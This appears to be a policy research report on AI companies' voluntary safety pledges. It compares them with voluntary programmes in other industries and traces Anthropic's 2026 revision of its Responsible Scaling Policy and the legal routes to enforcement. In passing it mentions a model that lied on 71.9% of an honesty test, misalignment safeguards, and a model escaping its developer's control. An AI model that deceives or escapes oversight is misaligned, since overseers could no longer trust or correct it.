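| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
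| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

These grades measure much more than whether companies keep their promises. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments, got the same framework grade as Z.ai, which signed them and hasn't published a framework. The Future of Life Institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, though no company had promised to do either. The reviewers decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute says it had to assume companies' official reports were true.

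The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's published frameworks as substantially implemented, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs more than a year after the deadline. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to the survey.

### Three disputed releases

Once a company publishes specific rules, outsiders can check whether it follows them. Gallagher describes three cases in which critics accused a company of releasing a model in breach of its own framework.

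The clearest case is xAI, which made an exception to its own limit within a week of setting it. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The company then released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher objects that a coding model that acts on its own may pose a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot.

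In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach its "High" level for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers never intended. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. OpenAI's reading may be sincere, but it makes the safeguards depend on an ability the company can't reliably measure.

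The third complaint is weaker. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

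A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong. But if its second answer was true, Google had still done the evaluations its framework required, and the remaining complaint is that outsiders couldn't see them for a week.

In all three cases the company denied that its rule had required anything more, and no independent body could decide whether it had. Simply counting violations would be unfair because it would favour the companies with the vaguest rules. xAI exposed itself to criticism by publishing a number, but Mistral has never set a threshold, so it can't be counted as exceeding one.

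### Which promises companies keep

The results partly support the suspicion that companies keep the promises that take little effort or are good for business. The best evidence comes from public reports on models, because a company that has already written a report could easily add another section. All sixteen White House signatories described their models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations, which take more work to produce and can contain bad news. All sixteen had also joined a forum for sharing information, simply by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute examine their models.

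Other results fit this pattern less well. Bug bounties are cheap for a large company and help it find faults, yet half the signatories scored zero for them. Work on society's greatest challenges is close to what these companies sell, but the average score was 35%, and Anthropic scored zero despite its high overall score. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to protect their model weights, so the very low score for weight security probably reflects secrecy as well as neglect.

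Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether companies have kept their promise to share information about dangers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have since signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but didn't say which companies had or what kinds of incident were involved. This may be one of the most valuable promises they have kept, but the forum's statement is the only evidence outsiders have. The Future of Life Institute also reports that OpenAI said in its survey answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

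Under the Seoul commitments, publishing a safety framework was easier than keeping the promise to halt. Twelve of the twenty signers published one. The Future of Life Institute says that four of the leading companies, including Anthropic in its 2026 change of policy, have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

### What companies would have done anyway

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a pledge had changed anything, because the company might have done the same without signing. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that the first group of signatories scored higher than the second. They doubted that the first group's extra weeks explained the difference, since both groups had had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. They thought it more likely that the commitments matched the first group's business practices better.

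The Seoul deadline offers better evidence of an effect. Wildeford reported from Paris that five of the original signers (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) published their first frameworks around the time of the summit there. They are unlikely to have all finished at almost the same time by chance, and METR's list stopped growing after the summit.

However, the summit may have affected only when companies wrote their frameworks. European officials were already preparing the code of practice for the AI Act, and companies that expected to need a framework for it had a reason to write one anyway. Comparing signers with non-signers helps little. In the institute's index, five of the seven Seoul signers have published a framework and neither of the two non-signers has. But both non-signers are Chinese, and so is Z.ai, which signed and published nothing, so differences in national regulation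 could explain the gap just as well as the pledge could.

Researchers could still reconstruct part of the missing record by scoring archived company documents from early 2023, before the White House commitments, on the same 30 questions. They could also score similar companies that never signed. Suppose signatories' scores rose from 40% to 53% by the end of 2024, while the other companies' scores rose from 30% to 41%. The other companies would have gained 11 points without a pledge, so the pledge would account for at most about two of the signatories' 13 points.

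## What voluntary programmes in older industries achieved

Researchers have made comparisons like this for several older voluntary programmes, which ran for years and had plenty of non-members. One was the chemical industry's Responsible Care, which Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop called probably the leading programme of its kind in the world. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it.

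### Whether members improved faster than non-members

The American version followed a fall in public trust. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of the public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. In October 1989 the main trade association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes listed over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as the Seoul signatories do. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

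King and Lenox used the toxic releases that American factories had to report by law between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were in the programme in 1990. They weighted the releases by toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A large paint factory, for instance, would be compared with other paint factories of its size.

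Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. Members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members.

The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They suggested that the programme might have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised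 large cuts since joining.

### Joining for cover and living off a shared reputation

Poor performers have the most to gain from joining a programme that doesn't check on its members. After an accident, a member can argue that it was following accepted practice, and poor performers are more likely to need that argument. If the programme can't turn them away, it fills up with them, a problem economists call adverse selection.

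Members may also free-ride on the reputation that others earn. Suppose ten companies of equal size share a reputation, and one of them can spend 10 on cleaner plants, which would raise the value of that reputation by 30. That company would get only a tenth of the benefit, or 3, so it does better to let others spend. A company with half the industry's business would get 15, and would spend the money even if nobody else did. King and Lenox thought Du Pont had enough at stake in the chemical industry's reputation to do this.

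Chemical companies did share a reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did more harm to others after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up its programme. Members thus gained some protection from one another's accidents, whether or not they had reduced their own pollution.

Both problems may have affected Climate Challenge, which the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry ran from 1995 to 2000. Each utility wrote its own commitment on greenhouse gases, reported on its progress and could leave without penalty. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 62 utilities that joined at the official ceremony in March 1995, 21 that joined later and 49 that never joined. To try to separate the effect of joining from the traits that led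 a utility to join, the study first estimated how likely each utility was to belong to each group, using facts such as its size and the voting records of its state's members of Congress. It then tested whether those likelihoods explained the utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

Early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners and participants as a whole did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative decrease at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. These seem to be yearly averages, because in their worked example an early joiner's emissions fall 70%, from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000. Few utilities could replace that much of their generation in four years, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

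Late joiners had spent less on air pollution controls before the programme than either of the other groups, but they still had reasons to sign. Nine months after the programme began, a non-profit listed Virginia Power among the nation's worst polluters, partly for not taking part. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already promised almost half of the cuts that the United States had pledged in 1992, so a latecomer could expect the programme to look successful whether or not it contributed.

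Early joiners tolerated such members, perhaps because their own departure could have ended the agreement. The early joiners were also larger, better known and under more political pressure, and that pressure may explain some of what they did.

### Cheap improvements and costly ones

Researchers have also studied the UN Global Compact to check whether members keep only the easy parts of a pledge. Launched in 2000, the Compact asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. In its first decade, a new member only had to send a letter from its chief executive and then report on its own progress each year. Nobody verified the reports, and the Compact removed companies only if they failed to send them for several years.

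Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, including 42 that joined the UN Global Compact. The title refers to members using their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to improve their image. The study used ratings by analysts who recorded each company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses among its suppliers. A company can earn a strength with a programme that achieves little, but to remove a concern it usually has to change how it does business.

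One study compared how each member's ratings changed after it joined with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years. Members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members, but also about 0.5 more concerns.

One objection is that analysts may look harder at companies that join, and so find more strengths and more problems. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found signs of extra attention only to strengths. The results were also in the same direction when they compared members with outsiders of similar size, profits and industry. But a company that expects a scandal has a reason to join beforehand, and 42 members is a small sample. The study is better evidence that membership failed to reduce serious problems than that it caused them.

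### When a voluntary programme worked

Responsible Care seems to have done much better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define the accidents studied as those causing at least one death or three hospital admissions.

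Since careful companies might be more likely to join, the researchers looked for something that pushed companies into the programme without directly affecting their accidents, and chose pressure from regulators over pollution. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a cut of 69.3%. When they instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated 0.66. The larger estimate is valid only if pressure over pollution doesn't also make companies more careful about explosions, which is doubtful. Even using the smaller estimate, they put the savings at $180 million a year.

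A likely explanation for this success is that a company bears much of the damage from its own accidents, in wrecked equipment, lost production and injured staff, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its pollution. Companies that already want to prevent accidents can make good use of one another's advice. Outside certification can't explain the success, because the association didn't require it until 2005.

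Certification has a disappointing record. Berliner and Prakash cited a 2013 working paper which found that programme members began to pollute less than non-members once outside monitoring started, but the published version reached a different conclusion. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that an audit isn't enough, perhaps because firms can adopt the required practices without achieving the intended results (means–ends decoupling).

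The industry still relies on these audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them. It also reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but gives no figures for non-members.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that effective programmes have forums for revising their rules, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, as well as impartial checks. The American nuclear power industry faced a threat of this kind. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory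 Commission could punish a company that ignored the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one instance the commission ordered a shutdown. But this is a single case, and the institute's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's.

Governments can't always make such a threat believable. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, using cases from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, concludes that companies carry out negotiated agreements when regulators can credibly commit to the goals. This is harder where political power is fragmented, as in Washington. In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut average new-car emissions to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Quandt (2010), in *Voluntary approaches in climate policy*, blamed the poor results of that agreement and a similar Swiss one partly on threats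 that the industry didn't believe.

A believable threat of regulation can also hide a programme's success from researchers. As the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) points out, new regulation would apply to every polluter, so members and non-members may both improve to avoid it, which would shrink the difference between them. This may be one reason the evidence on American programmes is mixed. An early study of the EPA's 33/50 programme on toxic emissions, for example, found that participants had made larger cuts than other companies, but later studies found little evidence of an effect.

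### Banks that left when politics changed

Members may also leave a programme if belonging to it becomes a liability. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under a United Nations initiative. Its members committed to reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, including emissions from the activities they financed, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 banks with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

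Large banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, around the time of Donald Trump's election, because they feared antitrust lawsuits. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership itself broke antitrust rules. The alliance dropped one of its requirements to keep its members, but departures spread from the United States to Canada and beyond, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025). On 3 October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance, though its guidance stayed available, as Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reported. A sister group for asset managers survived by asking less of its members. Later that month it stopped requiring them to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back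 Membership Goals* (2025).

Banks that left didn't always abandon their climate targets. *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025), by the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, reported that Wells Fargo had dropped its targets but the other five major American banks had kept theirs. The group considered those targets too weak and said that banks had continued to finance new fossil fuel projects throughout. Without a comparison group, this history can't show whether membership changed the banks' lending. It shows that a large membership doesn't guarantee that a pledge will last, and that competitors who make promises together can run into antitrust law. AI companies could face the same antitrust problem if they agreed to slow down together.

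### How much of this applies to AI

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and the largest developers have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they should be less tempted to free ride. Poor performers also find it harder to hide in a small group. In these respects AI looks more like nuclear power. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and no regulator with the power to order a shutdown backs the Seoul commitments.

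Success is also hard to measure when few companies take part, especially if the harms are rare. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's larger estimate implies that without the programme there would have been about four serious accidents a year for every 100 plants. Twenty AI companies with that accident rate would have fewer than one a year between them, so two or three years of records would give very little evidence of whether a pledge had helped. The catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks cover should be much rarer.

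Researchers therefore need to measure something that happens more often, and AI has no good equivalent of toxic emissions. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report emissions of the same chemicals every year. Wang and colleagues had to rely on whatever the White House signatories chose to publish. Many safety benchmarks also mostly track how capable a model is.

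Results from older industries seem optimistic as a guide to AI because AI is developing quickly. A chemical plant that joins a programme and changes nothing will probably pollute about as much as before, but an AI company may have to keep improving its safeguards just to stop risk from rising as its models become more capable.

The accident study gives some reason to hope that voluntary commitments can reduce dangers that also threaten the company itself, such as the theft of its model weights. A company has less to lose from a biological attack by one of its users, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Pollution also harms mostly outsiders, and Responsible Care's members did no better on it than non-members.

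## What it costs to break or withdraw a pledge

When a danger falls mostly on outsiders, a pledge to prevent it is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it. The earlier calculation of when a careless company signs used an invented penalty of 50. Real penalties can come from people who stop trusting a company that breaks a pledge, or from courts and regulators that find it broke the law. The clearest test of the penalty from lost trust began in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the best-known in the industry.

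### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

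The promise had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund describe in a footnote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

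Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay if the required safeguards aren't ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
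| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that can greatly speed up AI research | Anthropic would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | The industry should make a "strong argument"; Anthropic promises monitoring, tests and reports |
| Public reporting | Mainly documents about individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

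Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still promises to delay a very powerful model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. The second is when every competitor with such a model has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will wait until it has matched them. Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is what the company says it wants to prepare for. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

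In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and a RAND report had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

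The company considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which counts in its favour.

Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to add expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason not to. All the signatories of the Seoul commitments have the same incentive, as does any other company that judges whether its own models have crossed a threshold.

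### Whether one company can hold back alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to the public depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

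An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose the first company to build a certain model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careful and a 10% chance if it is careless. If one careful and one careless company are equally likely to build it first, the overall risk is 7.5%. If the careful company keeps a promise to pause, its rival builds the model first and the risk rises to 10%.

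But a company that paused and gave up billions in revenue would be sending a costly signal that the danger was real, and Williams and Freund think this could have spurred others to act together. If joint action would cut the risk to 2%, the pause is worthwhile as long as it has more than about a 31% chance of prompting such action.

Racing also leaves everyone less time for safety work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Suppose the race raises the two risks to 7% and 12%, while a pause by one company leaves its rival at 10%. The risk from racing is then 9.5%, and a pause needs only about a 6% chance of prompting joint action. Nobody knows the true figures, and a company that wants to carry on can easily choose ones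 that favour doing so, just as every developer can think of itself as the careful one.

Even if the argument is right, Anthropic could have made it in 2023. It already had strong competitors, and the escape clause shows that it had thought about what they might do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had recommended such clauses in an earlier report on if-then commitments. He reminded his critics of this in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could have put the condition in its main promise by offering to pause if its leading rivals accepted the same rule. The promise would have sounded less impressive, but readers would have known what the company was prepared to do.

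Anthropic's defenders reply that nobody knew how unfavourable the politics would become. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic employee, wrote, in a message Mowshowitz reprints, that "we misjudged what the environment would look like". Evan Hubinger, another employee, says he always expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation. Their disappointment is understandable, since governments were taking up AI safety quickly in 2023, but some observers predicted that competition would weaken the promises. A company relying on future regulation had good reason to state prominently that its pledge depended on it.

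### What people thought the promise meant

Some of Anthropic's staff had described the policy as firmer than it was. When a sceptic complained that it didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the person can't have read it, and quoted the sentence about pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Hubinger now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, and that Anthropic could still change them. His critics answer that a company that can rewrite a condition whenever it likes hasn't committed to it.

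In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepts that people could easily think it was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He doubts that the impression did much harm, because he has seen few specific accounts of people making important decisions based on it. Commenters say that some people chose jobs partly because of it. Much of the evidence consists of private conversations, so outsiders can't easily judge how much harm was done.

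Anthropic shares the blame for this misunderstanding because its own employees were spreading it, so it could easily have found out before February 2026. It acted better afterwards, correcting the impression publicly before any model required it to either pause or break its word.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, gives Anthropic credit for that but still thinks it broke important promises. He now treats its new commitments as statements of intent. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is harsher. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the company as dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

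Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk it was adding. They thought admitting the problem was better than either. But they also say they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They had learned little from the promise, so they lost less when Anthropic withdrew it than people who had believed it.

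### "Not a safe AI company"

Nine months later, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic's reputation published on 18 November 2026. It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI systems while racing to build them first, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It also alleges that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public despite having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suits it.

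The organisers timed the statement to Anthropic's share offering. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that it went online the day before the shares were due to start trading, and its introduction refers to the offering. The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

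A few signatories may have had commercial motives. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised xAI. Commercial motives can't explain why so many mathematicians and philosophers signed.

The evidence for the accusations is uneven. Anthropic's filing for the share offering supports the accusation about self-improving AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also reads the filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. But a company that admits to racing isn't necessarily misleading anyone.

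Anthropic announced the February revision with a long explanation, and the national press covered it, so "quietly" describes it poorly. The word may fit earlier changes better. A post called *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made a similar accusation in May 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.

The statement singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". It accuses Anthropic's rivals of taking part in the same race, and doesn't claim that they are safer than Anthropic, which had come first in the Future of Life Institute's July index.

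Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered a similar challenge in October. After a leak of draft legislation that Anthropic had privately shown to lawmakers, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked on X why anyone should trust the company. Amodei replied that its strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for others, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

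This explains why Anthropic builds powerful models, but it does little to explain the withdrawn promise. If rivals copy Anthropic when it raises its standards, they may also copy it when it lowers them. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse, and by July 2026 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported a retreat across the industry. Those companies could also have retreated because they faced similar competitive pressure, without copying Anthropic.

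### Whether promising more brings more punishment

Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion closed on 12 February, twelve days before the revision, and Anthropic announced another at $965 billion on 28 May. Its sales were growing so fast that we can't tell from these figures what investors thought of the change. The valuation might have risen even more without it, but some investors may have been relieved that the threat of a pause had gone.

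Critics treated the company more harshly than others that had promised less or kept fewer of their promises. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline by more than a year and xAI exceeded its own published limit within a week, but neither failure led to a campaign on the scale of the November statement.

This may be fairer than it seems. Anthropic's reputation for safety had helped it for years, including in recruiting researchers, so part of what it lost was an advantage Mistral never had. A company that promises little also gets little credit. Mistral, for example, came last in the July index, and complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers choose their own safety controls.

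The greater danger is that executives at other companies may conclude from the episode that the safest promise is one too vague to break. Critics who want precise promises have to be at least as hard on companies that refuse to make any.

Anthropic could also be penalised for supporting AI safety in public. It told investors that its views on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", including possible investigations and worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company in that position could lose favour whether it keeps or drops its pledges, though with different audiences.

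### When a broken promise counts as deception

A voluntary promise can acquire legal force through laws about honesty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it asks three things:

1. Did the company make a statement, leave something out or do something that was likely to mislead?
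2. Would it mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances?
3. Was it material, meaning likely to affect what consumers chose or did?

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The results depend heavily on wording, as three sentences show.

"We are committed to safety" would probably not be considered deceptive. Reasonable customers treat such language as ordinary promotion because it doesn't tell them what the company does. It could still mislead in some contexts, such as beside a list of tests the company had never run.

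A company that says "Companies should implement controls" is making a recommendation, not describing its own conduct, so the statement normally can't be false. The same is true of most of what Anthropic moved into its recommendations for the industry. But the sentence could be deceptive on a sales page if readers would naturally take it to mean that the company already had the controls.

"We will not deploy unless the test is passed" is much riskier. It states a definite rule, and a hospital choosing a model might rely on it. If the company was already releasing models that had failed, or never intended to follow the rule, the FTC would have a strong case. If the company meant the promise but changed its mind a year later, the case would be weaker, especially if it announced the change before releasing anything. The company would be at most risk if it changed its practice and left the sentence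 on its website.

The FTC has applied this reasoning to voluntary codes before. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge concerned its claim to follow the advertising industry's own code of conduct. Google had no legal duty to adopt that code, but once it said it complied, the claim had to be true.

This route has two weaknesses for AI pledges. A promise about catastrophic risk may not be material to consumers, who have little personal stake in it when they choose a chatbot. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Google had to pay because it was already under an order from an earlier case. A first offender would normally get such an order, and would risk fines only if it violated that order.

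### What investors can sue over

Securities law, which protects people who buy shares, draws a similar line. A false statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, given everything else they know. Courts dismiss claims based on vague promotion, which they call puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that a health insurer's general statements about integrity and obeying the law were too generic for investors to rely on, even though regulators later found serious failings.

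A statement becomes riskier when it describes a particular product or fact. After the first 737 MAX crash, in 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, alleged that Boeing already knew that part of the flight control system posed a safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million to settle in 2022, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

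By the same reasoning, "safety is at the core of our mission" is probably puffery. "We tested this model for severe risks before release" is a statement of fact, and could be a material misstatement if the tests never took place. "We believe the risk is low" falls in between. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion can mislead investors if the company doesn't hold it, or if the company leaves out facts that undermine the basis a reader would assume it had.

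The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Investors can sue it over a material misstatement in its registration document without proving that it intended to deceive them. It also lacks the statutory protection that more established companies have for forecasts, although courts may still excuse a forecast that comes with clear warnings.

Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in its rival SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One is that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Another is that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that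 the company had told them everything was safe. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

Securities law gives a company a reason to describe its safety work accurately to investors, but much less reason to keep a promise. A company that abandons a pledge and clearly discloses this has usually complied with the law. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe don't own the company's shares, so they can't sue under these rules.

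### How California turned frameworks into a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to follow what they have written. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework has to explain how the company sets and assesses its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights and who in the company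 makes sure it follows the rules. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who report serious dangers get protection against retaliation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

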